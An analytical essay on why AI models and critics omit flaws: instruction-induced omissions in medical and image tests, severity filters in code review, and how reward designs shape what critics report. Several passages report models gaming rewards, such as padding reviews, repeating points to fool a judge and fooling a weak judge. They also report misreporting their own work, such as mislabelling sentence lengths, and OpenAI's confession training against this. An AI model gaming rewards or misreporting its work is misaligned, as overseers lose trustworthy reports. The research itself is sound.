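Researchers can test whether an instruction makes a model leave something out by giving it the same material twice, once with an open request and once with a narrow one. Shin used this within-item design on medical scans, and measured omissions only on scans where the model reported a dangerous finding under the open request. If the model doesn't report a finding under the open request, it may be unable to detect it, so omitting it under the narrow request is weak evidence that the instruction caused the omission. The gap is the share of findings reported under the open request that the model omits under the narrow one.

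Suppose a model reads ten scans. It reports the dangerous finding in eight of them under the open request, and in two of those eight under the narrow one. We calculate the gap over those eight scans, so it is 6/8, or 0.75. If we treat the open run as the measure of detection, the reporting rate under the narrow request is one minus the gap, or 0.25.

### A second finding beside a nodule

For the main experiment, Shin combined eight descriptions of a lung nodule with eight dangerous findings, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air compresses the lungs and heart, to make 64 written descriptions of scans. Each of four models received three instructions. The open instruction was to report all clinically significant findings, the focused one was to give a detailed work-up of the nodule, and the strict one was to report only the nodule. Two judge models read each response, and a finding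 counted as reported only if both agreed that the response included it.

The models reported the second finding almost every time under the open instruction. Under the focused instruction, GPT-4o reported it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. No model reported it under the strict instruction.

When Shin repeated the focused test three weeks later, the models completed the nodule work-up in 91% of cases, so they weren't failing at the job in general. In this repeat, the two OpenAI models reported the second finding in 19% to 20% of cases, about twice as often as before. The judges read each response in full this time, so some of the original omissions may have been findings that the models mentioned after the first 1,500 characters, where the judges had originally stopped reading. The companies may also have changed the models in the meantime.

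The effect was weaker in 36 driving scenes, where the models had to report on the vehicle ahead while something else, such as a child entering the road, posed a danger. The models reported the other danger in 58% to 97% of scenes under the focused instruction and 8% to 33% under the strict one. Shin attributes the weaker effect to salience, since a child in the road is harder to ignore than a line in a scan report. That is plausible, but the driving scenes also came with a different and simpler request, so the comparison doesn't isolate salience.

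Another test used 24 of the scan descriptions and varied how many questions about the nodule the models had to answer. With no questions, the models reported the dangerous finding every time. With one, they almost never reported it, and their average response fell from 1,770 characters to 189. With three, the average rose to 1,046 characters and Haiku reported the finding in 88% of cases, but the OpenAI models still never mentioned it. Short responses therefore can't be the whole explanation for the omissions.

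### Differences between models

Shin also gave the 24 descriptions to three more capable models. GPT-5 never reported the second finding under either narrow instruction, but its reasoning often used up the space for its answer, so the focused instruction had only nine usable comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the finding in at most 9% of cases.

Claude Opus 4.8 reported the finding 83% to 96% of the time. In one response, it explained that it couldn't "ethically ignore" the finding, even though the request covered only the nodule. It still reported the finding 96% of the time when it was told that mentioning any other finding or safety warning was banned and would count as a failure.

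The ability to reason before answering didn't protect GPT-5, and GPT-4o did no better than its smaller version. Shin suggests that companies give different weight in training to following instructions and to reporting dangers, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### An object in a chest image

The image experiment is modelled on a study in which 83% of radiologists searching chest scans for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added. Shin made 48 test images by adding either a yellow star or a faint disc to the left or right side of 12 chest images. The narrow request was to count the pairs of ribs, and the open one was to describe everything, including anything unexpected or artificial.

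| Model | Reported the star, open request | Reported the star while counting ribs | Reported an object when there was none, open request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 0% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 54% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 50% | 0% |

GPT-4o gave 22 usable pairs of responses about the star. It reported the star only under the open request in 21 pairs, and only while counting in none. If the request made no difference, each of those 21 reports would be equally likely to come under either request, and the chance of all 21 coming under the same one would be 2 × (1/2)<sup>21</sup>, or about one in a million.

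The last column comes from 11 of the images without an added object. GPT-4o claimed to see an artificial object in four of them (36%), so some of its correct reports may have been guesses. Across both objects, it correctly reported the object in 86% of the matching images. If it guessed at the same 36% rate when it hadn't recognised the object, it recognised the object in about (0.86 − 0.36) ÷ (1 − 0.36), or 78%, of the matching images. That is still far above its rate of zero while counting ribs. No model invented an object while counting.

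The open request makes the gap look larger than it might otherwise be, because it tells the model that the image may contain something artificial. A plain request to describe the image would be a fairer comparison. Two of the 12 images were duplicates, and another two were an anatomical drawing and a photograph of equipment rather than x-rays. When Shin removed these, every difference stayed in the same direction, though two of the smaller ones for Claude models were no longer statistically significant.

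### How far to trust the results

Shin is the paper's only author, and nobody else appears to have repeated the experiments. The 64 descriptions reuse the same eight nodules and eight dangerous findings, so they are less varied than 64 separate cases would be. When Shin allowed for this repetition, the 95% interval for GPT-4o's 8% widened to between 0% and 23%, which is still far from 100%.

The two judges, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also among the models tested. Rescoring Haiku's responses without Haiku as a judge left the main results unchanged, but the paper reports no similar check for GPT-4o mini. The author spot-checked the judges' decisions, but no radiologist checked them.

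A small pilot used real chest x-rays with nothing added. One model reported an enlarged heart when given an open request but left it out when asked to count ribs. Shin could not calculate a reliable rate because the judges disagreed too often about real clinical findings and the models refused too many of the requests.

### Whether the models are only obeying

If a model is told to mention only the nodule and does so, it has followed its instructions, and it seems odd to call that blindness. Shin replies that instructions cause the human version too. In the original gorilla experiment, people watching a video missed a person in a gorilla suit because they had been told to count basketball passes. In a medical example, eleven of twelve eye specialists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had melanoma. On this view, following instructions is how the blindness arises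 in both people and models, rather than a rival explanation for it. Shin adds that obedience makes the danger worse, because a model that follows a badly chosen question more faithfully will leave out more.

The point about danger is convincing, because an unreported collapsed lung is just as dangerous to the patient when the model was following instructions. The comparison with people is weaker, at least for the strict instruction. People who miss the gorilla say afterwards that they didn't see it, but a radiologist who saw everything and obeyed an order to mention only the nodule would also score zero. The strict results therefore show that the models obey a ban, but not what they noticed.

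The focused instruction doesn't forbid reporting other findings. A doctor who asks for a detailed work-up of a nodule would almost certainly want to know about a collapsed lung, and a model that leaves it out has interpreted the request too narrowly. This is the most important result for critics, because a request to check a paper's statistics also doesn't forbid mentioning its missing control group.

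### What the model noticed during the narrow run

Shin concludes that the instruction affects reporting rather than perception, because the model reports the finding once the request is open. This doesn't quite follow, because the open run shows only that the model can detect the finding when the request gives it a reason to look. During the narrow run, it may have registered the finding and left it out, or it may never have registered it. Asking the model afterwards wouldn't settle this, because it can read the scan again, while a person has to rely on memory.

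The written scans also make detection easy. They describe the dangerous finding in words, so the model presumably only had to recognise its importance and repeat it. A critic usually has to work a flaw out, for example by comparing two numbers that are pages apart. A narrow request might stop it from making that comparison, which would lower the detection rate as well as the reporting rate.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, compared how often models mention a problem in their reasoning with how often they mention it in their answer. They gave six models an image and a task with a hidden problem, but didn't ask them to look for problems. One task asks for information about a lipstick whose product page gives one brand in its title and another in its specifications. When the models had to write their reasoning before their answer, GPT-4o mentioned the problem in its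 reasoning in 40.9% of cases but in its answer in only 17.7%. If every problem in an answer also appeared in the reasoning, GPT-4o's reporting rate was 17.7/40.9, or 43%. The gap between reasoning and answer was 14.5 percentage points for OpenAI's o3 and almost zero for the four open models.

So GPT-4o often identified a problem in its reasoning but left it out of its answer to the same request, a pattern Shin's design can't show. But the reasoning was part of the visible reply, and GPT-4o may have treated a warning there as enough. Without the instruction to reason first, it mentioned the problem in 35.4% of its answers, about twice as often as with the instruction.

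Yan and colleagues also asked about the problems directly, for example whether the object in the task was present, and o3's accuracy rose from 31.5% to 83.5%. This is weaker evidence, because every example had a problem and the right answer was always the same within each category, so a model could score well in a category by habit. Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model, scored 96% and 76% in the two categories where the right answer was "no", but 18% and 3% where it was "yes", much as a model that usually says no would. o3 did well in all four categories, so a habit of giving one answer can't explain its improvement.

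### Adding a critic with an open request

Shin also tested a remedy. GPT-4o mini wrote narrow reports on the 24 scan descriptions and left out the dangerous finding every time. Shin then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each report with the original description and told it to flag any critical finding the report had omitted, and it flagged all 24.

Shin also ran the critic on 24 matching descriptions with no dangerous second finding, because a critic that always complained would have scored the same. It raised a false alert on three of them but never invented an emergency. In one, it disputed the classification of the nodule and the recommended follow-up. In the other two, it objected that the report didn't mention something normal or unchanged.

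Even this rate produces many false alerts when dangerous findings are rare. Suppose 10 scans in 1,000 have one. A critic with the same performance would catch all 10 and raise about 124 false alerts on the other 990, so roughly one alert in 13 would be right. Many of the false alerts might be quick to dismiss, but a busy department could start ignoring every alert, including the correct ones.

The perfect score is less surprising given that Sonnet had already reported nearly all such findings under an open request, and the request here was effectively open too. Each description also had only one dangerous finding to restore. The test shows that a critic can fill a gap left by a narrow instruction, but not that the critic's own list would be complete if there were ten flaws, or if the critic had also been given a narrow instruction.

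### Severity filters in code review

Companies often give critics narrow instructions. A team tired of trivial comments, for example, might tell its code reviewer to report only serious bugs. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, a guide for developers, warns that this can make a better reviewer look worse. According to the guide, Opus 4.8 is better at finding bugs than earlier models, but may also follow instructions such as "be conservative" or "don't nitpick" more faithfully. It may search the code just as thoroughly and identify the bugs, but leave out those it considers too minor. Precision usually rises as a result, while measured recall can fall.

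Suppose a program has 5 severe bugs and 15 minor ones, and the prompt asks only for severe bugs. An older model detects 4 severe bugs and 6 minor ones but follows the instruction loosely, so it reports 8 of the 10. A newer model detects all 5 severe bugs and 9 minor ones, and reports only the 5 severe ones.

| Measure | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 10/20 = 0.50 | 14/20 = 0.70 |
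| Reporting rate | 8/10 = 0.80 | 5/14 = 0.36 |
| Recall, all bugs | 8/20 = 0.40 | 5/20 = 0.25 |
| Recall, severe bugs | 4/5 = 0.80 | 5/5 = 1.00 |

The newer model has done exactly what the team wanted, but plain recall ranks it lower.

Shin found that Opus 4.8 reports a dangerous second finding even when the instructions forbid it. This is compatible with Anthropic's warning if whether the model reports a flaw depends on how much harm omitting it would do. The model would then report a collapsed lung under any severity filter but could omit a clumsy error message.

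Anthropic gives no figures for this effect, and it has an interest in blaming a drop in recall on its customers' prompts. Other evidence is consistent with the explanation but doesn't test it. *CR-Bench* (2026) found that four code-review agents all had higher recall for high-severity defects than for low-severity ones. The agents may have left out minor defects on purpose, or severe defects may be easier to find. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 148 findings and Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 199. Sonnet's precision was higher (56% versus 49%), but it missed 17 more bugs than Haiku. Sonnet also scored better on a measure that gives severe bugs more weight, as we'd expect from a reviewer that leaves out minor bugs. But these are different models, so Sonnet may never have detected the bugs that only Haiku reported.

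To test the explanation directly, researchers could use the within-item design, running one reviewer on the same code with and without the severity filter and counting the bugs it reports only without the filter. If nearly all of those bugs were minor, the filter would be working as intended. Any severe ones would be bugs the filter had wrongly suppressed. Trębacz and colleagues varied their reviewer's instructions, but they did so to see how recall trades off against precision.

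The bugs that a severity filter removes could well include severe ones, because the filter depends on the critic's own judgement. Bianchi and colleagues' checker often understated severity, and filtering by its labels would have dropped 28% of the substantive mistakes it found.

### Reporting first and filtering later

Anthropic recommends separating the search for issues from the selection of findings. It suggests instructing the reviewer to report every issue, including minor and doubtful ones, and to estimate its confidence in each and how severe it is. A later step removes or ranks the findings. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* repeats the advice for a newer model. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* cautions more generally that developers should re-test a technique measured on one model before using it on another.

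The filter can still drop a real bug, but the bug is now on record. If the newer model in the example lists all 14 bugs it detected and a later step keeps 9, someone can inspect the 5 it removed and lower the threshold without running another review. When the model filters its own findings before writing anything, those 5 bugs never appear in the critique.

The fuller list may still omit flaws, because a model may stop early or wrongly decide that something isn't a flaw. It will also contain more false findings if the new instruction only makes the model more willing to object. In Jin and Chen's tests, the prompts that made GPT-4o reject more correct programs also reduced the number of faulty programs it accepted on one set of problems from 19 to zero. The later step therefore has to recognise false findings reliably, or the developers will have to do that work.

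For teams that want only one step, Anthropic suggests replacing a word like "important" with a concrete threshold. Its example tells the model to report any bug that could cause incorrect behaviour, a failed test or a misleading result, and to leave out only style and naming issues. The model still has to judge each bug, but it no longer has to guess what the team considers important.

Anthropic's code-review product mostly follows this order. Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes several agents that each look for a different kind of problem, and a further step that checks their findings against how the code behaves. The system then removes duplicates and ranks the rest by severity. Customers can limit the number of minor comments, and the documentation suggests having the summary state how many similar items were left out. Readers can then at least tell that the list is incomplete.

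But customers write such limits in a file that the system gives to every agent, including the ones that search for bugs. One suggested rule is to report problems in a certain folder only if they are "near-certain and severe". An agent that follows this rule literally will drop doubtful findings before the checking step can examine them, which the prompting guides advise against. Anthropic doesn't say whether this lowers recall. A team could find out by moving its limits to a separate step after the review and comparing the two lists of findings.

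## Training experiments and what their rewards pay for

A critic's training also affects which flaws it reports. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. If a critic gets the same reward for naming one flaw as for naming five, training does not favor naming all five.

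Suppose an answer to a maths problem has five flaws, and only the first two make the final result wrong. The table gives the reward under four scoring rules as the critic names more of the flaws. (The figures for repaired answers are invented.)

| What the reward measures | First flaw only | First two | First three | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the critic calls the answer wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
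| Share of repaired answers that are right | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Share of flaws named, complete list | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Share of flaws named, list with only the first two | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only scoring against the complete list of flaws rewards the critic for every flaw it names. If the reward comes from people's ratings of whole critiques, naming another flaw raises the reward only if the raters notice it and like the critique better for it.

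### When a doubtful finding is worth reporting

Critics are often unsure whether something is a flaw, so a reward for more findings can also produce more false ones. Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for the value of a code-review finding to the developer who reads it:

value = P(correct) × *S* − *V* − P(incorrect) × *F*

Here *S* is the cost that a correct finding saves, *V* is the cost of checking it, and *F* is the damage from a false alarm. If the finding is correct with probability *p*, it is worth reporting when

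*p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F* > 0

Collecting the terms with *p* gives *p* × (*S* + *F*) > *V* + *F*, so the reviewer should report the finding when

*p* > (*V* + *F*) ÷ (*S* + *F*)

With *S* = 10, *V* = 1 and *F* = 3, the threshold is 4/13, or about 0.31. A finding with a 0.4 chance of being correct is worth 4 − 1 − 1.8 = 1.2, and one with a 0.2 chance is worth 2 − 1 − 2.4 = −1.4.

A reviewer that followed this rule perfectly would still leave out real flaws. If it drops ten findings that each have a 0.2 chance of being correct, about two of them will be real.

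The threshold for reporting a flaw depends on its severity. If missing a bug would mean a loss of 100, the threshold falls to 4/103, or about 0.04, so the reviewer should mention even a faint suspicion. If the loss would be 2, the threshold rises to 0.8. When missing a flaw would mean a smaller loss than checking it, the threshold is above 1, and the reviewer should leave the flaw out even when certain it is real. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

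So the rule favours severe flaws over salient ones, provided the critic estimates *p* and *S* well. If it estimates a bug's *S* at 2 when the true value is 10, it will require a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.31 before reporting the bug.

*V* and *F* are small when a reviewer's only job is to score another model's code during training, because no developer reads the findings. With *V* = 0.1 and *F* = 0.5, for example, the threshold is 0.06. Trębacz and colleagues accept over-sensitive checks here and advise against using the same reviewer to report findings to developers. They present the formula as an aim and don't say whether they used it as a reward when they trained their reviewer.

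### Rewards for the right verdict

The simplest reward depends only on the verdict. Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-CRITIX*, trained a critic to read the record of an AI agent's work on a programming task, explain what happened and decide whether the agent had succeeded. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward was

+1 if the verdict agrees with the software tests, and −1 otherwise

If the agent failed after making five mistakes, the critic gets +1 for saying so, whether its explanation names all five or none.

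The critic may still have learned to list mistakes from an earlier stage of training, in which it learned to imitate explanations written by GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, and its explanations included the agent's mistakes. Reinforcement learning then penalized the critic for moving too far from the model that this earlier stage produced. But Hu and Chong haven't yet evaluated the explanations, so we don't know how complete they are.

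The accuracy of the verdicts did rise, from 57% before training to 66% after imitation and 78% after reinforcement learning. But a critic that approved everything would also have scored 66%, because 66% of the attempts in the test had succeeded. The original model approved almost everything and recognised only 51 of 14,704 failed attempts. Imitation raised the share of failed attempts recognised to 62%, and reinforcement learning raised it only slightly further, to 64%. This share does not measure how many of the flaws in each attempt the critic named.

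Other projects use similar rewards. In *DeepCritic* (2025), a critic of maths solutions gets 1 for a correct final judgement and 0 otherwise. In *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026), critics get 1 for picking the only fully correct program from a list of two to five. The lists vary in length to discourage guessing.

Guessing is a bigger problem when there are only two options, because a critic that knows nothing still gets the reward half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that 20% to 30% of models' correct choices between two answers came with flawed critiques. In one example, a critic correctly preferred the first of two answers about the French Revolution, but praised its structure and wrote that both answers were factually correct. The human reviewer had preferred it because the other answer contained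 historical errors. A verdict reward would pay this critic in full. (The 20% to 30% may be too high, because the researchers judged critiques by their similarity to a human's, and a good critique can make different points.)

### Rewards for a repaired answer

*RefCritic* adds a reward for critiques that help another model correct its answer:

reward = *J* + *λ* × *R*

*J* is 1 if the critic's verdict is right and 0 otherwise. The other model uses the critique to revise its answer eight times, and *R* is the share of those revisions that are right. *R* counts only if the original answer was wrong and the critic said so. The weight *λ* was 0 for the first 600 steps of training, because producing the revisions takes a lot of compute, and 1 for the next 300.

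The researchers added the second term because good verdicts hadn't led to useful critiques. Training a critic by imitation raised the accuracy of its verdicts on answers to competition maths problems from 52% to 81%. But the share of problems that the other model got right after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critiques often gave vague advice or restated the problem.

Reinforcement learning with the verdict reward alone raised that share to 18.5%. Another round of the same training raised it to 19.6%, while a round that included the repair reward raised it to 21.2%. So the repair reward helped, but the verdict reward accounted for more of the improvement, even though it does not depend on the explanation. Perhaps a critic that checks an answer carefully enough to give the right verdict usually finds an error in the process.

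Naming a second flaw increases the critic's reward only if the model that does the repair would otherwise miss that flaw and can solve the problem when given a complete list of flaws. The critic could also earn the full reward by giving away the solution. The researchers removed critiques that seemed likely to do this from the imitation data, but the reward doesn't penalize it.

*Critique-RL* (2025) also trains critics first to detect errors and then to give useful suggestions. In one example, a critic trained only in the first stage found the error but gave such poor advice that the revised answer was still wrong. A repair reward would give that critique the same score as one that found nothing.

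Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, trained the model that receives the criticism instead of the critic. The model answers a science question, then reads a remark that disputes the answer, asks for a check or expresses support. The remark doesn't reveal the right answer. The reward depends on the model's answers before and after the remark:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
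| Wrong | Right | 1.0 |
| Right | Right | 0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

These rewards penalize the model for abandoning a right answer. Suppose its first answer is right with probability *p*, and it has one alternative, which is right whenever the first answer is wrong. Keeping the first answer has an expected reward of 0.6*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*), and switching has an expected reward of (1 − *p*) − *p*. Keeping is better when *p* is above 1.1/2.7, or about 0.41. With a reward for the final answer alone, the model should switch whenever *p* is below 0.5.

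Training raised average accuracy after the remark from 38% to 51% for the smaller of two models and from 45% to 56% for the larger. Rewarding only the final answer had made almost no difference. A separate step that settles on a final answer accounted for 2.6 points of the larger model's gain.

This reward isn't given for naming more flaws, but it could affect how many flaws a critic should report. If the model reading a critique can resist false criticism, *F* is lower, and the critic can report flaws it is less sure of. However, Xu and colleagues' remarks were general, and a detailed false finding might be harder to resist.

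### CriticGPT and people's preferences

CriticGPT is now an old model, but McAleese and colleagues describe in detail how they trained it on people's ratings. Contractors first edited ChatGPT's code to insert bugs and described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. They were supposed to check that a critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the team didn't strictly enforce this.

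The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own bug descriptions. For each critique, the contractor answered these questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

- Does it point out the inserted bug?
- Does it miss any clear and severe problems? (The researchers call this comprehensiveness.)
- Does it contain a nitpick?
- Does it contain an invented problem?
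- How concise is it?
- How good is it overall, compared with the others?

The team used the overall rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rank a critique. They then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Naming another real flaw therefore increased the reward only if it tended to improve the overall ranking. Contractors had instructions to favour critiques that were accurate and comprehensive, but also concise and free of nitpicks, so an extra finding could raise or lower the reward.

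Contractors also had to recognise what a critique had left out. The inserted bugs helped, because a contractor knew about at least one flaw before reading any critique. Contractors agreed more often about which critique was better when the code had an inserted bug. In automated tests, critics trained only on comparisons of critiques of unaltered code did much worse at catching bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the contractors' disagreements produced a worse reward model.

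### What CriticGPT learned to leave out

Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT much better at catching inserted bugs than ChatGPT. CriticGPT's developers estimate that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to do as well.

The results were less clear for bugs that people had caught in ChatGPT's ordinary answers. CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on these bugs when the team used reinforcement learning alone. McAleese and colleagues say this was because CriticGPT had become more conservative, gaining precision but losing recall, and because it had received less training than the production version of ChatGPT. CriticGPT had both higher precision and higher recall than a ChatGPT model with a similar amount of training, so it would be wrong to conclude that training on preferences always lowers recall.

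Training taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. This is some of the best evidence that a reward can change which flaws a critic reports. Contractors knew about the inserted bugs, so a critique that named one was likely to rank well, while other findings presumably brought less reward and might have looked like nitpicks. The team didn't test whether CriticGPT still detected the errors it left out.

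### A search for longer critiques

The team recovered some of the lost recall with a search that favours critiques with more findings:

1. The search makes CriticGPT begin its critique by quoting part of the code, and CriticGPT writes four different continuations.
2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The search makes CriticGPT add another quotation to each of the two, again with four continuations each. It scores the eight results and keeps the best two.
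4. It repeats step 3 twice more, which gives 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques in total.
5. From the 28, it picks the critique with the highest value of

reward model's score + *b* × number of quoted passages

The bonus *b*, added for each passage a critique comments on, sets how much the search favours longer critiques. Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to a critique that comments on three passages and 1.4 to one that comments on five. With *b* = 0.2 the totals are 2.6 and 2.4, so the shorter critique wins. With *b* = 0.4 they are 3.2 and 3.4, so the longer one wins. An extra comment raises the total if it lowers the reward model's score by less than *b*.

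The bonus is the same for true and false comments, so the search relies on the reward model to keep out the false ones, which it did imperfectly. The team tried four values of *b*, which gave averages of two to five quoted passages, and the more comprehensive critiques also had more nitpicks and invented bugs. The team didn't know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole process for each one. Their standard setting averaged four passages.

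The team also had people edit CriticGPT's critiques. The edited critiques were much more comprehensive than the ones people wrote alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's critiques, though more than people's. The trade-off between comprehensiveness and these faults was better than any CriticGPT achieved by itself.

This is partly because people editing the critiques often kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own. Deleting false comments raises precision, but only new comments can raise recall, so a flaw that CriticGPT left out would usually have stayed out.

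Writing more didn't always help critics find more flaws. In another experiment, contractors had to choose between a correct and a faulty solution to a difficult programming problem. Critiques from an early critic, which didn't use the search, didn't significantly help them. The researchers think the critic couldn't spot the bugs, and a bonus for longer critiques doesn't solve that problem.

### Rewards for each listed flaw

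A more direct way to encourage complete critiques is to pay for each flaw on a list. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sphinx*, did this for code review, using a checklist of points that a good review should cover. In simplified form, their reward is

reward = *γ* × points covered ÷ points on the checklist

The factor *γ* is 1 for a review of reasonable length and falls as the review gets much longer than the reference. If the checklist has five points, each point that a short review covers adds 0.2 to its reward.

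This training raised the benchmark's coverage score from 24.1 to 25.7 for a small model and from 28.4 to 30.2 for a larger one. When the researchers instead rewarded the small model based on a judge model's assessment, it scored 25.1. Rewarding each point scored only 0.6 higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Without the length penalty, the small model learned to pad its reviews. Their word overlap with the reference reviews fell from 11.5 to 3.3, while the coverage score stayed about the same, at 25.4. Padding may have raised the score on faulty programs by covering more points and lowered it on correct ones, where the right review is "No comment". The paper gives only the combined score for this test, and correct programs count for a tenth of it.

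Wang, Wang and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to reward recall. Their critic chose between two answers, and they wanted to give it extra reward for making the same main points as a human reviewer. When they measured this by recall, the critic learned to make too many points, and its benchmark performance fell even as its reward rose.

Recall had worked well as a measure of finished critiques. In a preliminary test, it agreed with people's judgements of 46 out of 49 critiques, compared with 45 for the best version of F<sub>1</sub>, which combines precision and recall. Recall failed as a reward because an extra finding cannot lower it, so the critic gained by adding any finding with the slightest chance of a match.

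F<sub>1</sub> sets a higher bar. If a critique has *a* findings, the list has *h* entries and *M* of them match, then

F<sub>1</sub> = 2*M* ÷ (*a* + *h*)

Adding a finding that has a probability *q* of matching a new entry changes the expected score to 2(*M* + *q*) ÷ (*a* + 1 + *h*). This is an improvement when

*q* > *M* ÷ (*a* + *h*) = F<sub>1</sub> ÷ 2

So a critic with an F<sub>1</sub> of 0.5 gains by adding any finding with more than a 0.25 chance of a match.

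Wang and colleagues switched to F<sub>1</sub>, but with a cut-off. A critic got 0 for the wrong choice and

1 + *λ* × *B*

for the right one, where *B* is 1 if F<sub>1</sub> is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. (An answer in an invalid format got −1.) Training with this reward gave more accurate choices than training on the verdict alone.

Because of the cut-off, most findings don't increase the critic's bonus. Suppose the human reviewer made four main points. A critique that contains only one of them has an F<sub>1</sub> of 2/5, or 0.4, and earns no bonus. A critique that contains only two has an F<sub>1</sub> of 4/6, or 0.67, and earns the full bonus, so including the third and fourth points doesn't increase it. If all its findings match the reviewer's, a critic needs a recall only just above one third to earn the full bonus.

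In long training runs, the critic learned to exploit this reward too, by repeating the same point many times and getting credit from the judge model for the repetitions. The researchers then instructed the judge to check for repeated points first. *EnGRICH* (2026), which compares several ways of training critics, avoids the problem in its evaluation by matching each finding to at most one of the three to seven points on its list, and each point to at most one finding.

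### Rewards computed from incomplete lists

All these rewards depend on the checklist. In *Sphinx*, a language model writes a version of a code change, and the checklist comes from comparing that version with the code the project's developers accepted. The checklist therefore misses any bug that both versions contain, and it may include harmless differences between them. Twenty people reviewed a sample of 30 cases and gave the benchmark good ratings, including for completeness, but reviewers can also overlook missing items.

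A critic that names a real flaw missing from the list gets no credit for it, and with a length penalty or an F<sub>1</sub> reward it can lose marks. Suppose a finding is correct with probability *p*, a real flaw is on the list with probability *c*, and false findings never match. The chance of a match is then *p* × *c*. A critic with an F<sub>1</sub> of 0.5 gains by reporting the flaw only if

*p* > 0.25 ÷ *c*

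If the list contains half of the real flaws, the critic gains by reporting a flaw only when it's more than 50% sure the flaw is real. If the list contains a quarter of them or fewer, the critic gains nothing by reporting a flaw, even when it's certain. If the list contains between 26% and 47% of them, as the estimates in *PROBE* suggest, the confidence required ranges from 96% down to 53%.

The effect is worse when the list leaves out some kinds of flaw more than others. Suppose the people who make the list notice 90% of obvious flaws and 20% of obscure ones. The threshold is then 0.28 for an obvious flaw and 1.25 for an obscure one, and a probability can't exceed 1. A critic that could tell the two kinds apart would learn to report only the obvious flaws, even if it detected both. No experiment here tests this prediction directly, but CriticGPT's omission of errors that were rare among the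 inserted bugs is consistent with it.

Developers could reduce this problem by checking findings that aren't on the list and rewarding the real ones. That adds work to each training step, and training would still do little to encourage the critic to look for flaws that the checker can't confirm.

### Training models to confess

A model that reviews its own work may also have an incentive to hide flaws if admitting them lowers its reward for the work. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that removes this incentive. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its main answer. The confession lists every instruction the answer should have followed, including implied ones, and reports whether the answer followed each. It also lists any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls.

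A separate reward model scores the confession on three things:

- whether the list of instructions is complete
- whether the report on each one is accurate
- whether it covers the uncertainties

This score has no effect on the reward for the main answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the arrangement to an anonymous tip line, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). A model that cheats on the task keeps any reward it got for cheating and earns another for reporting that it cheated.

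In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled each sentence with the required number, whether or not the sentence had that many words. In its confession, the model reported that the letter didn't meet the requirement. Going through the instructions one by one probably makes the confession more complete, since the model can't stop after the first failing it thinks of.

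In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. If that is a share of all answers, the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke an instruction. It would be about 9% if the model broke an instruction in half of its answers, and 22% if it did so in a fifth of them.

According to OpenAI, almost all of these omissions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. That would make them failures of detection, which a reward for honest reporting can't be expected to fix.

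The researchers also trained a model with a weak judge. The model learned to fool the judge in its main answers, which a stronger evaluator rated worse as training went on. An equally weak judge scored its confessions, yet they became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed in nearly all the cases where it hadn't complied. Admitting the cheating was apparently an easier way to earn the confession reward than fooling the judge a second time.

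OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful account, backed by evidence, is generally easier to produce than a false one that convinces the judge. This explanation is more persuasive for false statements than for omissions. A model that denies breaking an instruction has to invent evidence that it complied, but it can leave out a subtle mistake without inventing anything. To penalise the omission, the judge would have to find the mistake in the main answer without the model's help.

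## Observations of code reviewers in daily use

Code review products rarely show developers everything the model wrote. After the model searches for flaws, other steps merge, check, rank and drop findings, so developers may not see a flaw even if the model described it correctly.

A user in the forum thread *Bug bot efficiency* quotes Cursor's description of how its reviewer, Bugbot, worked at launch. Bugbot read each code change eight times, in a different random order each time. It merged similar findings and dropped any bug that only one pass had found. It then removed unwanted categories, such as documentation errors, and used another model to check for false positives.

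Dropping bugs found only once removes false findings, but it also removes bugs that are hard to find. If the passes are independent, a bug that each pass finds with probability 0.5 has a 96% chance of being found at least twice. For a bug with probability 0.1, that chance is only 19%, although there is a 57% chance that at least one pass finds it. On the earlier mixture of flaws, half at 0.9 and half at 0.1, the rule lowers expected recall from 0.78 to 0.59, which is the same as two passes without the rule. But a false finding that each pass produces with probability 0.05 is reported 6% of the time with the rule, instead of 34%.

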